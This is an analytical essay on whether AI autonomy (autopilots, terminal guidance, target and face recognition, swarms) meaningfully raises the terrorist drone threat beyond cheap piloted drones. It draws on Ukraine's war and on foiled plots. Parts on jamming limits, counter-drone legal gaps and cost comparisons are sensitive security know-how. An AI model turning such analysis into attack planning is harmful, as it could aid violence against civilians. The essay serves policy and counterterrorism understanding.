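# Does AI autonomy add much to the terrorist drone threat beyond cheap remote-piloted drones?

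## What can terrorists already do with cheap piloted drones?

Terrorist and insurgent groups have flown drones for more than twenty years. They use them to scout, to film, to direct other weapons and, since the mid-2010s, to attack. A person steers most of these drones remotely. Armies have begun to use software for parts of the pilot's work, and the war in Ukraine has sped up this change, so analysts now ask whether the same software would make terrorists much more dangerous.

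The relevant measure is autonomy's *added capability*, meaning what an attacker can do with it beyond what the same attacker could do with piloted drones, cars, guns and any other weapons within reach. An autonomous drone that destroys a truck on a test range adds nothing by this measure if a person with a $500 drone and a headset could have destroyed the same truck.

### From a pilot to software that picks the target

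People use the word "autonomous" for several different machines. The least autonomous is the remote-piloted drone, which a person steers for the whole flight over a radio, mobile-phone or cable link. Even this drone relies on a good deal of automation. In *Moving Targets*, the military-technology journalist Hambling (2025) recalls that the autopilot did most of the flying in the first mass-market camera drone, DJI's Phantom of 2013. The autopilot held the aircraft still in wind, so a buyer could fly it straight away.

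A drone's autopilot can fly a preset route with nobody steering if it is given a list of positions before launch. This needs no AI. Russia's Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136, works this way and can fly more than 1,200 km. In *On the Horizon*, the terrorism researchers Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage (2025) explain that it follows its waypoints and dives on a fixed coordinate, and that it cannot look for a new target on the way or chase one that moves. The Geran-2 is automated but does not interpret anything it flies over, though news reports of such drones striking cities at night may make them sound like AI weapons. Groups with a state sponsor have had similar aircraft for years, so the baseline threat already includes long-range attack without a pilot.

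A drone uses AI when its onboard software interprets what the sensors pick up. With terminal guidance, a person usually chooses the target on the video feed and marks it, and the software steers the last part of the flight. More autonomous software searches an area, recognises a target and selects it. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage describe the Scout, a small drone made by the Ukrainian company Saker, as able to recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and to strike without an operator. Coordination between drones is a separate capability. Drones form a swarm when they adjust their behaviour to one another, so a group can launch many drones at once without having a swarm.

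### Twenty years of terrorist drones

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage describe terrorists' adoption of drones as punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of little change broken by short bursts. Their first quiet period runs from the 1990s to 2014. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack, looked into using a remote-controlled helicopter. Hezbollah, with Iranian help, flew a drone over northern Israel in 2004 and launched at least three during the 2006 war, all of which Israel shot down. The FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus in 2011 over a plan to fly aircraft carrying explosives into US federal buildings. Few of these efforts did any harm.

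The surge in terrorist drone use came from the Islamic State between 2014 and 2018. The group bought commercial drones in quantity and used them to scout Syria's Tabqa Air Base before capturing it in August 2014. It also used them to correct artillery fire, guide suicide vehicles through city streets, drop explosives and film the results. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage attribute this to cheap and capable consumer drones, a central organisation with its own supply network, and territory where the group could practise with little opposition. A cell in a European suburb does not have such territory.

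It is less clear how much damage the Islamic State's drones did. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage call them low-cost and high-impact, but also say the group's propaganda exaggerated their tactical effect. Hambling says the drones caused alarm and delayed operations but did little serious damage, and that American jamming largely countered them. The two accounts are consistent if the drones helped the group mainly by scouting and directing other weapons, and less by dropping bombs.

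Terrorists' drone methods plateaued after 2018. Other groups copied the Islamic State's methods, Hamas on the largest scale. In *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil (2026) count more than 100 modified commercial drones in the attack of 7 October 2023. The first drones hit cameras, observation towers and communications along the Gaza border, which slowed Israel's response while fighters broke through. Those fighters did most of the killing, on the ground with guns.

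Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's Assad government in December 2024, had a specialised drone unit and its own production sites. It used FPV drones (small, fast aircraft whose pilot sees through the onboard camera) against tanks, artillery and command posts. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage cite reports that Ukrainian intelligence sent the group about 150 FPV drones and about 20 experienced operators. If those reports are right, Ukraine thought it was worth sending operators as well as drones.

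The Houthis in Yemen have always been an exception to the plateau. Iran gave them designs, technical help and training, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in February 2024 that their longest-range drone could fly 2,500 km. They have struck Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. A combined missile and drone attack on a Yemeni military camp in 2020 killed 79 people, according to the Lowy Institute's *High-tech drones are changing warfare*. In January 2024, a drone from Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia backed by Iran, killed three American soldiers in Jordan. These attacks are among the deadliest drone attacks by non-state groups, and they depended far more on a state's help than on clever software.

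Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage forecast in March 2025 that the war in Ukraine would set off a new burst of terrorist drone innovation. They expected groups to copy the war's mass launches, first-person-view (FPV) drones and long-range strikes, and they singled out AI and autonomous systems as developments that would disrupt the earlier pattern.

Terrorist drone attacks seem to have since risen sharply in parts of Africa. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) cites a count by Morocco's Policy Center for the New South of more than 30 drone attacks in the Sahel between September 2023 and June 2025, with 82% of them in the last four months. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, carried out many of these attacks. Around Lake Chad, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) began experimenting with armed drones in 2022 or 2023, according to Lawfare. In December 2024 it sent four against a Nigerian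 base as part of a wider assault that injured five soldiers, according to *ISWAP Use of Weaponized Drones Alter the Battlefield in Lake Chad Basin* (ADF Magazine, 2025). The group later acquired 35 drones, according to a Nigerian newspaper report cited in *ISWAP Turns to Armed Drones* (ADF Magazine, 2026). In late October 2025 it attacked four Nigerian positions at once, with armed drones in a key role, killing five soldiers and burning a base. Nigerian troops killed 50 of the attackers.

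The forecast of more attacks looks accurate, but the part about AI is harder to judge. Solano reports that groups in Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Nigeria and Somalia are using commercial quadcopters fitted with explosives, which is roughly what the Islamic State flew over Mosul a decade ago. The key points at the top of the article, which the publisher labels as AI-generated, also include a claim that terrorist groups increasingly use AI-powered drones that need no operator and are harder to jam. That claim is not tied to any named group or attack, so it is weak evidence that the shift has happened. Death tolls also need careful reading. JNIM's attack on a Malian base at Boulikessi killed more than 100 soldiers, but that figure covers the whole assault, and the drones' share is unknown.

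### What the FPV drone changed

Hambling argues that small drones should be taken more seriously now than in 2016, mainly because of FPV drones. Ukrainian soldiers who had raced such drones as a hobby turned them into guided weapons. A basic one costs less than $500 to assemble, reaches about 20 km and can fly at around 160 km/h, fast enough to catch a moving vehicle. Precision at that distance used to require a missile. FPV drones are cheap enough that soldiers use them against individual infantrymen.

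Hambling cites a February 2025 report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that attributed 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems to small drones. In June 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) attributed more than 90% of all Russian losses to drones. In September 2026, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones make 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*).

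The trend in these numbers is hard to doubt, though they aren't directly comparable. One measures wrecked equipment, another losses, and another strikes, and the 2026 figures come from the Ukrainian side, which has reasons to advertise its drones.

The older figure is more useful for judging what autonomy adds. Within a month of it, Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage quoted the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn's judgement that people remotely pilot the "vast majority" of drones in the war. Small drones were therefore already doing most of the damage to Russian equipment when people piloted nearly all of them. The 2026 figures can't support the same argument because more drones now have some terminal guidance on board.

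A terrorist cell can't count on an army's results, however. Ukraine set out to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. That is so many more than the 302,000 casualties in ten months of 2026 that most drones must kill nobody, even allowing for the different years and for the drones that crews use on vehicles and buildings. The ratio does not transfer directly to a terrorist attack, because soldiers under drone attack disperse and dig in, as a crowd of civilians would not. But an army can make up for failures by launching more drones, while a plotter with one or two aircraft and no practice has little margin for things going wrong.

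### Countries at peace

Outside war zones, there have been many plots and very few attacks. Paterson and Khalil find that the number of violent plots involving drones has risen sharply over the past five years. In 2023 British police arrested a doctoral student who had built a drone for the Islamic State with a 3D printer. In 2024 American authorities stopped an Arizona teenager who wanted to attack the Phoenix Pride parade, and Skylar Philippi, a Tennessee man who was preparing to attack a power station. Belgian police uncovered a plot against the prime minister, Bart De Wever, and other politicians in October 2025. A month later police in Queensland arrested seven people who had 20 kg of explosive material, homemade guns and one armed drone.

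More cases emerged in 2026. Kuwait arrested an alleged Hezbollah cell with at least half a dozen small drones in March, and in August it announced the arrest of an Islamic State suspect trained in explosives and drones, according to Gulf News' *Kuwait foils terrorist plot targeting vital facility* (2026). In June the FBI said it had broken up a plan to attack a mixed martial arts show on the White House lawn with explosive drones and snipers. It arrested at least five people, and the show went ahead safely before about 4,300 spectators, according to sUAS News' *FBI thwarts multi-drone terror plot targeting Trump's White House UFC event* (2026). The details of that plan remain allegations from officials, some of them anonymous.

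There are few completed attacks on record, however. In 2018 two explosive-laden drones went off near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He survived, and The Spectator's *I'm worried about drone terrorism* puts the number of injured at around ten. In 2021 insurgents in Iraq, where there was still armed conflict, sent drones against the home of the prime minister, Mustafa Al-Kadhimi, who also survived. None of the drones in Paterson and Khalil's list of domestic cases, which runs to late 2025, killed anyone.

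Explosives are a large part of the reason. Hambling, who is generally alarmed about drones, writes that munitions tend to be the hardest part of an operation and that skilled bomb-makers are scarcer than drone pilots, though he adds that a drone can do harm without a bomb. The small consumer models that most plotters can get also carry very little, a limit that Dass (2026) stresses in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*.

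Skill is a weaker barrier than it was. Almost anyone can fly a camera drone, and Dass reports that Islamic State supporters have circulated instruction manuals online since April 2024. An FPV drone still takes real practice, and Paterson and Khalil conclude that domestic extremists will not be able to match what armies do on the battlefield. They add that developing AI navigation takes advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge, so a small group that tried to build its own autonomous drone would need more skill at the start, even if it later needed fewer skilled pilots. This would not apply to a group that bought the technology ready-made.

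Detection has worked much better on the ground than in the air. In the foiled plots above, police reached the plotters before any drone flew. But Paterson and Khalil cite some 350 drone intrusions over 100 American military installations in 2024, and weeks of investigation failed to identify the operators. Most of the credit for the low death toll belongs to ordinary police and intelligence work, so the toll does not prove that defences against drones work. The list of foiled plots also leaves out any that police never heard about.

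Terrorists have killed many people with vehicles and guns, which need no bomb-maker and little training. A man with a truck killed 86 people in Nice in July 2016, and another with a pickup killed 14 in New Orleans on 1 January 2025. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 killed 51, after scouting his targets with a drone. In countries at peace, the deaths so far do not support the view that technology is the larger danger. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, reports that some analysts hold this view. They think jihadists can no longer mount an operation as sophisticated as the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that advanced technologies now pose equally dangerous threats.

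Terrorists want more than deaths. Dass expects the panic from a drone attack to far outweigh the physical harm, and drone sightings alone have closed major airports. Unlike a truck, a drone can also fly over a wall and let the attacker stay at a distance. That may explain why so many of the cases involve a guarded politician or a power station, which would be hard to reach with a car or a gun. The Phoenix parade and the White House show are exceptions, because the alleged target in both cases was a crowd.

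## What do autopilots, terminal guidance and recognition software add to one drone?

The pilot of an attack drone has to keep it on course, find the target and steer the drone into it. Software can now do each of these jobs, though it does some much better than others. Armies want the software mainly because enemy jamming drowns out the radio signals between drone and pilot. Terrorists who attack civilians seldom face jamming, so the software may help them much less.

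### Autopilots

An autopilot senses the drone's tilt, height and position and adjusts the motors many times a second, so the pilot does not have to balance the aircraft.

Two open-source projects, ArduPilot and PX4, offer free autopilot software. Hobbyists started ArduPilot in about 2009, and PX4 grew out of a student project at the Swiss university ETH Zurich at around the same time. Surveyors, farmers and university laboratories rely on them. Terrorists could have used a free autopilot for most of the time they have flown drones, so autopilots are already part of the baseline threat. A ban would hurt the civilian users and probably wouldn't keep anyone from getting the software, since copies exist all over the world.

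A drone flying a preset route can do less than one with a pilot. It goes to a fixed coordinate, which is good enough for hitting a building but not a car that has since driven off. A pilot with a video feed can follow the car, or call off the attack if the place turns out to be empty.

Most preset routes depend on satellite navigation, which jamming can disrupt. Some newer drones instead compare the ground below with stored images. Cruise missiles have done this for decades, according to *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, an essay from the defence news site TWZ. The main change is therefore the price.

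### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance takes over from the pilot for the last stretch of the flight, when the radio link is most likely to fail. The link can fail because of jamming or because a drone close to the ground drops out of the pilot's radio line of sight.

The benefit against jamming has a ceiling. Suppose a group launches 100 piloted drones and jamming stops half of them, so that 50 arrive. If jamming had no effect whatever on the drones, 100 would arrive. Perfect immunity therefore doubles the number at most. In general, if jamming stops a share *j* of piloted drones, immunity multiplies arrivals by 1/(1 − *j*):

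| Share of piloted drones that jamming stops | Most that immunity can multiply arrivals by |
|---|---|
| None | 1 (no gain) |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |

Half is a reasonable estimate of the share of drones lost to jamming at the front in Ukraine, where jamming reportedly brings down somewhat more than 50% of FPV drones, many of them jammed by their own side. Real guidance will less than double arrivals because it sometimes loses the target. If it lets half of the drones that jamming would have stopped get through, arrivals rise by 50%. This calculation also leaves out gunfire, nets and faulty explosives, assuming that they stop both kinds of drone equally often.

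Some published claims far exceed this ceiling. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%, a 3.5- to 8-fold improvement. Resistance to jamming could explain all of this gain only if jamming stopped well over 70% of the piloted drones. More likely, part of it comes from staying locked on the target after the drone drops out of radio line of sight, and part from making up for mediocre pilots.

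Counterterrorism officials should worry most about the help terminal guidance gives mediocre pilots, because it matters even when nobody is jamming the drone. Software that flies the last few hundred metres removes some of the need for practice, but the pilot still has to get the drone within sight of the target and pick it out. The software also adds less against slow or stationary targets, which take much less skill to hit.

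### Jamming away from the battlefield

If nobody is jamming, *j* is zero and immunity to jamming adds nothing. In the United States in 2025, there was normally no jamming around civilian targets. The communications regulator let only a few specified authorities jam satellite navigation and tightly limited other kinds of jamming. Aviation law treats a drone as an aircraft, so it is illegal to interfere with one in flight. Four federal departments (Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy) had express authority to counter drones, under restrictions, but a city police force guarding a parade did not.

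Even military bases made little use of their powers to stop drones. There were hundreds of drone intrusions over American installations in 2024, and the authorities did not bring the aircraft down. A terrorist in those conditions would not have needed AI to overcome jamming.

In December 2025, Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act extended the power to stop threatening drones to state and local police who have had federal training. Police still need equipment and trained officers, so jamming is likely to spread first to large events and well-guarded sites and to remain rare elsewhere.

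As police jam more, piloted drones become less useful and drones that don't need a radio link become relatively more valuable. Jamming still stops the cheap drones that most plotters can get, so this isn't a reason to avoid it. But the capability that autonomy adds will probably grow first at guarded targets. That exception to the general picture matters because several of the known plots targeted politicians with bodyguards.

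### The same protection from a cable

Armies also found a way to resist jamming that needs no AI. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable back to its pilot, and radio jamming cannot affect the signal inside it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) says Russian developers worked on these drones and on machine vision at the same time, probably to avoid waiting for the vision software to mature. Wire-guided weapons are a decades-old idea, but from mid-2024 the cable drones gave Ukrainian forces serious trouble because they were precise and simple enough to make in large numbers. A Ukrainian company commander said that by May 2025 his own side was concentrating on them too.

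In mid-2025, a cable added $200 or more to the price of an FPV drone, and a system for locking on to a target added a few hundred dollars. Both were large additions, since the basic drone cost less than $500. The cable's weight also reduces how much the drone can carry, and the cable can snag or break. Ranges of 10–20 km were standard for cabled drones, though Ukrainian forces claim to have hit targets 42 km away. Each cabled drone still needs its own pilot for the whole flight.

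AI guidance adds almost nothing for an attacker whose only problem is jamming, because a cable costs about the same and lets a person do the aiming. The case for AI is stronger when the attacker has no practised pilot or wants nobody at the controls.

### How well AI guidance works in Ukraine

The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. It cited January 2024 footage of Russia's Lancet-3, a one-way attack drone with an automatic lock-on mode, locking on to an armoured vehicle and then veering into a pile of debris at the last moment. It also cited a Ukrainian manufacturer that called the technology "raw" after almost two years of testing. The manufacturer said terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones but had trouble following moving targets on the small quadcopters used at the front. It also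 said FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

Manufacturers have an incentive to praise their products, so this one's complaints deserve some weight. They are hard to reconcile with the 70–80% success rate that Bondar reported two months earlier, though that figure may describe the better systems in favourable conditions.

AI guidance has spread a good deal since then. Ukrainian interceptor drones made "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026, according to a New York Times report by Maria Varenikova, reposted by JL (2026). By June, Ukraine was also sending AI-enhanced attack drones against Russian trucks, fuel tankers and railway wagons well behind the front, as described in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (2026).

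NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), from late October, gives the fullest description of a current system. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes an FPV drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian units use it. At the company's test site, NPR's reporter watched a pilot select an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot let go of the controls and the drone flew itself to the car. In 2025 the other manufacturer had named moving targets as a weakness, so this looks like progress. But it was a single run staged by the company, so it doesn't establish a hit rate.

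The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, speaking of AI in war generally, told NPR that superior AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". Resistance to jamming alone could produce that gain only if jamming stopped 99.99% of piloted drones. It cannot have stopped that many, because piloted drones had done most of the damage to Russian equipment by early 2025.

In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Мартищенко, 2026), a Radio Svoboda report on the Ukrainian army's use of AI, a speaker who works with these systems says enthusiastically that the software can spot a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all. That is twice the distance at which the manufacturer said FPV cameras failed in 2025, although the speaker's remark is not a measurement. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a September article by the news agency УНН, is more reserved. It says that AI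 helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but concludes that it cannot yet fully replace the operator.

The June 2025 verdict is therefore out of date on how widely armies use terminal guidance. It is less dated on who chooses the target, since The Fourth Law's head of testing told NPR that humans still do.

### Software that picks the target

Object recognition software takes over that choice. Developers train a program on many images until it can classify what the camera sees, for example as a "tank" or "truck", with some degree of confidence. The Fourth Law's software was trained on hours of combat footage. Whoever deploys such a system must also set the confidence level required for an attack. A lower threshold means that the drone attacks more real targets but also makes more mistakes.

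TWZ argues that drones which choose their own targets will change war more, and sooner, than networked swarms. A pilot has to stay in radio contact with a drone and usually has to be within about a dozen miles of it, often much closer. A drone that needs no contact could search for moving vehicles hundreds of miles away, with no control signal for defenders to detect. TWZ expects the technology to reach non-state groups too, because the software and sensors are sold commercially and getting cheaper.

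The military half of this argument is convincing. An army wants to destroy trucks wherever they are, and almost any truck on an enemy supply road will do. In a city at peace, "truck" describes thousands of vehicles that a terrorist has no particular wish to hit. If the target is a building, an autopilot can already reach it. If it is one particular vehicle, a class label does not single it out, whereas a pilot watching the video may be able to. Recognition would add most for a group that wanted to hit a type of thing across a wide area, which is closer to insurgency than to the plots that police have uncovered in Europe and America. (A group that does not care whom it hits may not need recognition at all.)

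Russia now seems to be using self-targeting drones in attacks on cities. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia missed it and hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe AI chose the final target, based on wreckage from this attack and several others. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising the same investigation, calls the system experimental. Ukraine is a party to the war, but wreckage is better evidence than a manufacturer's promise.

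Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator. She also cites Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin's estimate that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia is using the city as a test range to calibrate the guidance. If he is right, even a state that has worked on this technology since 2023 still needs large-scale trials to make it reliable, and a terrorist cell could not run such trials.

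Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser on military technology to President Zelenskyy, says that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). He explains that after interference, the standard program keeps the drone looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another version makes it strike wherever it is, according to a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting (*Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, 2026). Jamming can still spoil the drones' aim, so they are not immune in the sense used in the calculation above, which meant reaching the intended target, but they still come down on something and can do harm there.

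### Recognising a named person

Face recognition would let an attacker's drone look for an individual rather than a class of target. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies autonomous weapons, gave The Cipher Brief a scenario in which terrorists send drones to Capitol Hill to find the members of Congress who voted for a certain bill. He thought the drones could attack "only those particular congressmen" and spare staff and bystanders, and he called this perfectly plausible in the near future.

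He gave no accuracy figure, and drone footage is hard for face recognition software to use. The software works best on a sharp, well-lit picture taken from the front. A drone's camera is small and moving, and it films from above, where it often captures hair or a hat. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, has spent years funding a programme called BRIAR to recognise people from a distance and from above, which suggests that ordinary software can't do this reliably.

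The Ukrainian figures allow a rough comparison between recognising vehicles and recognising faces. A vehicle about 3 metres wide is some 20 times as wide as a face, so a camera that can just recognise the vehicle at 500 metres has to come within 25 metres of a face to get the same number of pixels across it. With Radio Svoboda's more optimistic figure of one kilometre, the distance is still only 50 metres. Telling one person from another also takes more detail than telling a truck from a tree. Better cameras will extend these distances, but they cost more.

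False matches are another problem with the scenario. Software that recognised 60% of the people on its list and wrongly matched one stranger in 1,000 would be doing well from the air. In a crowd of 5,000 that included five people on the list, it would find three of them on average but also pick out about five strangers, so most of its matches would be wrong. A longer list makes this worse because the software compares each face in the crowd with more people.

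The ability to spare everyone else is therefore the first part of Kallenborn's scenario to fail. Terrorists who could accept that failure would have less reason to want face recognition. A human pilot has the same poor view from above but can use context that a face-matching program ignores, so a pilot is probably the better choice for now against a single well-known target.

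## Does autonomy let a few people do the work of many pilots?

The pilot of an FPV drone wears goggles and steers for the whole flight, so one pilot flies one drone at a time. Most terrorist cells have only a handful of members. If software did the flying, the size of an attack would depend on how many drones the cell could buy and arm. That could add far more to the threat than a modest gain in one drone's accuracy.

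*Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) argues that terrorists could easily order 50 drones online but would struggle to find enough people to fly them. It cites a 2008 study by Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell, which estimated that performance falls sharply once one person handles more than about four drones. At that limit, 50 drones need 13 pilots. A large group might train that many, but a lone attacker or a small cell could not. The limit is lower for FPV drones, because the study was about supervisory control, in which software does most of the flying and a person makes the decisions.

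The limit applies only to drones in the air at the same time, so one pilot can fly ten drones one after another with no new software. Launching them together matters mostly because it gives a defender less time. Kallenborn and his colleagues reckon that, all else being equal, five drones can do five times the damage of one. They reckon the damage can be greater still where there are defences, because many defences cope badly with several drones at once. An assassination needs only one drone to reach the target. At an undefended target, extra drones have no defences to overwhelm, so harm should grow at most in proportion to the number of drones, and probably more slowly once people take cover.

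Their longer study, *A Plague of Locusts?* (2022), is a theoretical assessment, not a count of attacks. It weighs the attractions of using many drones, including mass casualties, precision, publicity and less risk to the attacker, against the skills required, the steep learning curve and the chance of failure. The authors think the most likely users are jihadists and other Middle Eastern militants, and name the Islamic State, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis. These groups are also the best able to recruit and train pilots, so the pilot shortage that autonomy would fix is least severe for the groups most likely to use many drones.

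### Salvos, stacks and swarms

*Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, says that only drones that exchange information and reassign targets among themselves after losses come close to being a swarm, though news reports use the word for almost any large drone attack. It classes a hundred drones on preset routes as a large salvo, and by this test Russia's raids with hundreds of Shaheds are also salvos. Pettyjohn describes a third arrangement, the "stack", in which operators coordinate drones at different heights over the same area, using the upper ones to watch and the lower ones to strike.

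| Arrangement | What coordinates the drones | Pilots during the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Salvo on preset routes | A plan made before launch | None |
| Stack | Operators in contact with one another | About one per drone |
| Swarm | Software on the drones | One supervisor, or none |

Against a fixed target, then, a salvo already avoids the need for many pilots without any AI. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, mentions reports that the Islamic State and Hezbollah already send drones along programmed routes. A swarm adds the ability to attack moving targets or adjust when some of the drones fail.

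Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, points out that defenders can attack the communication between drones in a swarm, a weakness that a simple mass launch does not have. Making armed drones communicate and adapt is also a serious technical problem, and he expects non-state groups to find it especially hard.

In the same paper, Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction because they could kill very large numbers of people and could not adequately distinguish civilian from military targets. He expects a truly massive swarm to need full autonomy because people could not manage its movement and targeting. The label has legal consequences, since existing treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and from celestial bodies, and he thinks it would justify new treaties too. But the term is defined inconsistently,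 and he cites a count of 20 definitions in use within the American government alone.

The label is not a very useful guide to terrorism. Enough armed drones could kill a great many people whether or not they communicate, and autonomy does not supply the drones or the explosives. The second reason also fits poorly with Kallenborn's scenario of drones that pick out particular members of Congress, which he and his co-authors called "mass discriminatory terrorism" in 2022. Software recognises faces badly from the air, so the earlier paper is the better guide for now.

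In a more recent HSToday article, *From Autonomy to Swarms*, Kallenborn and the former police officer John Sullivan expect terrorists and criminals to launch more drones at once and use more AI. They acknowledge that swarming would raise the cost and difficulty of an attack, and they tell officials to compare drones with the alternatives "because novel does not mean better". They also suggest a swarm could be worth the trouble for the publicity alone.

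### Ukraine's small swarms

*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), Pettyjohn's study for the Washington think tank CNAS, found that drones in Ukraine had operated "in stacks rather than swarms". That finding needs some revision because Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company, has since put coordinated groups of drones into combat. A typical mission uses three drones, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. One scouts the route, and the software then decides which of two armed drones will strike, and when. In SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than a hundred times in a year, usually with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight.

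Reports from 2026 disagree about how widely drone swarms are used, partly because they differ on what counts as a swarm. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions. They help develop that software, and they do not say how many of the missions involved more than one drone. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, reports that Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, claims one swarm can now include up to 690 drones but concedes that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread. RUSI judges, in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, that neither Ukraine nor Russia has used swarms on any meaningful scale. Militarnyi agrees, and describes coordinated groups of three, eight or even 25 drones as tactical.

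Pettyjohn's claim that there are "no true swarms" is out of date, but the broader point that people do most of the coordinating in the war still looks right.

Terrorists may benefit more from a simpler development, in which one person supervises several drones that fly themselves most of the way. RUSI notes that a 2007 study put the limit at five vehicles per operator even with perfect automation, and that one operator can now control 100. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map, the software plans a route for each drone, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. This suits cargo deliveries, the use the ministry reports, because they can arrive one after another. For one operator to carry out simultaneous strikes, software would have to steer the final minutes too.

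The measured savings in labor are much smaller than the number of drones per operator suggests. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a single pilot in one Ukrainian unit runs five bombers, but that ratio counts only the pilot. *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (Defense One, 2025) reports that Swarmer's software cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month.

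Drones need a lot of work on the ground. In DroneXL's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Startup Swarmer Raises $17.9M In Record Defense Tech Funding* (2025), Swarmer's Kupriienko says one operator could control 20 drones or more, but each drone needs a team to carry, prepare and check it. "This is what limits the scale," he says, though he has a commercial interest in saying otherwise. RUSI likewise counts drivers, engineers, and communications and munitions specialists supporting each operator.

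If flying takes up a share *s* of the labour, software that does all the flying lets the same people field at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as many drones. If flying is half the work, they can field at most twice as many. To field ten times as many, flying would have to be at least 90% of the work, which is hard to reconcile with what Kupriienko and RUSI describe.

However, this calculation may understate how much autonomy could help terrorists. An army crew has to prepare each day's drones that same day, whereas a plotter planning a single attack can spread the preparation over months. Pilots might then be the only thing in short supply at launch.

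### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025 was a patient, one-off attack of this kind. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, spent 18 months smuggling small FPV drones into Russia and hiding them in trucks near five airbases. It used 117 drones in the attack.

Estimates of the damage vary by a factor of two. Kyiv says it hit 41 aircraft and did up to $7 billion of damage, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). HSToday gives an American estimate of 20 damaged aircraft, ten of them destroyed. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, cites open-source estimates of at least 22. The two lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because they nearly match and do not come from the attacker. They amount to one aircraft for every five or six drones. The strike on the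 fifth base failed because munitions exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

Spiderweb, the best-known mass drone attack of the war in Ukraine, apparently did not replace any pilots with software. According to Tochnyi, an open-source research group, President Zelenskyy said that each drone had its own operator and that all the operators worked from Ukraine.

The AI's role is less clear. According to Aviacionline's *SBU reveals footage from Operation "Spiderweb" against Russian bombers*, the SBU says it combined AI with manual control and that some drones that lost contact continued along a preset route, which an ordinary autopilot can do. The Strategist goes further and says terminal guidance kept the drones locked on to their targets after jamming cut off the pilots. Borsari thinks AI may have helped at the end of the flights but found no direct evidence of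 it. The published video doesn't settle the matter, because a drone without a link can't send back video even if it hits its target. Tochnyi counted only 41 clips for 117 drones and thinks the most likely reason is that some launch sites lost their connection to the phone network. AI was at most a backup, and nobody outside the SBU seems to know how often it mattered.

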